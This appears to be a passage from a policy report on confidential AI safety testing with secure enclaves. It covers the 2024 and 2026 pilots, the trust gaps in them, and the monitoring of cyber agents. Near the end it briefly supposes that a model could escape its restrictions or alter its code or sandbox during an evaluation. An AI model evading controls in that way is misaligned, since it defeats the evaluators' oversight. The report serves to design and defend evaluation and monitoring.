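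Hidden data also makes elicitation harder. If the people tuning a model can't read its failed answers, a formatting error could lower its score without anyone noticing. A host can release a separate practice set for finding such errors. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, does something similar with AILuminate, a test of how models respond to harmful requests. It publishes practice prompts and keeps others hidden so that developers can't tune their systems to the hidden ones.

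#### Keeping both sides' secrets from each other

The US centre is working with OpenMined on tests that keep the data, the model or the benchmark confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces the research agreement and reports no results. NIST mentions measuring AI's effects on workers and productivity as possible uses, so the agreement is not only about national security.

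The project will use OpenMined's software PySyft, which others have already tried. PySyft can work with a secure enclave, which keeps data encrypted in memory so that the company that owns the machine cannot read it. In the setup that Trask and colleagues describe, either the developer or the evaluator rents the machine, and the renter can switch it off but has no other privilege. The processor then signs a fingerprint of all the software on the machine, and both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to.

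Each side then uploads its secret material and its code. Both must approve the code before it runs, but they can hide parts of it from each other if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. After the run, the results go to whichever side the two agreed on, and the machine shuts down. In principle, this keeps the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the evaluator.

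The first pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic, in 2024, involved no secrets. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes, with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. Most of the rest was spent agreeing on what to run. Two governments would probably need much longer, because they would have to negotiate legal terms and review more complicated code.

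In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners used the method on a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The non-profit AVERI tested the model with unused AILuminate prompts, and Singapore's institute used its own private prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google didn't see the prompts or the answers. AVERI's staff could read and grade the answers from their run, so confidential testing need not prevent evaluators from looking for faults.

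Trask and colleagues report that the pilot fell short of its design in several ways. Some of Google's code used methods that AVERI could not inspect or check against the approved list, a limit AVERI knowingly accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own service signed and verified the report that was supposed to prove what was running.

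Google was therefore the developer under test, the owner of the cloud and one of the parties vouching for the enclave. AVERI's questions were better protected than in an ordinary test, but that protection still depended partly on Google. Using another company's cloud would reduce that dependence. The 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's cloud, with checks by Microsoft and NVIDIA.

Even with an independent cloud, both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which supplies the keys behind the signature and some firmware that nobody else can inspect. They also have to assume that the manufacturer and the cloud company won't collude against them. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves, for instance by inferring secrets from side effects such as timing. The 2024 team warned that large clusters of chips could leak information about a model in the same way.

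The evaluator also has to trust that the developer loaded the right model, because an enclave can prove which software ran without proving that customers will get the same weights. Checks that continue after release could help. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes technology that would let an auditor confirm that the model in use is the one outsiders tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses secure hardware to make benchmark results verifiable and keep the benchmark's contents private. An institute that runs its own tasks for a partner could use the same kind of proof to show which program produced the score.

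According to MINT Research, AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The public therefore learned that the method could be run but not how the model performed. Before testing begins, a government that wants others to rely on its confidential tests should settle what it may publish.

Cyber tests would be much harder to run this way. The pilot used one graphics chip and sets of prompts, while a cyber agent may need many chips for the model, a network of simulated machines and thousands of commands. Confidentiality would also stop the developer from seeing whether an evaluator, or the agent itself, was misusing a model that had no safeguards. After the incident at AISI in July 2026, developers may be reluctant to give up that oversight.

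Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a dangerous model automatically, because any change the model made to its weights or sandbox would alter the fingerprint. But they describe how an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had signed its fingerprint. A model that escaped its restrictions might do the same, so the enclave would have to keep checking its software during the run. The evaluators would still need to monitor what the agent did within its permissions.

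The institute with 100 cyber tasks can't wait for these problems to be solved. It can run the 25 evaluation tasks itself with the partner's scaffold, and let a specialist from the partner watch the run and read the transcripts. The partner would then have to take much less of the result on trust, and the tasks would not leave the institute unless the model was closed.
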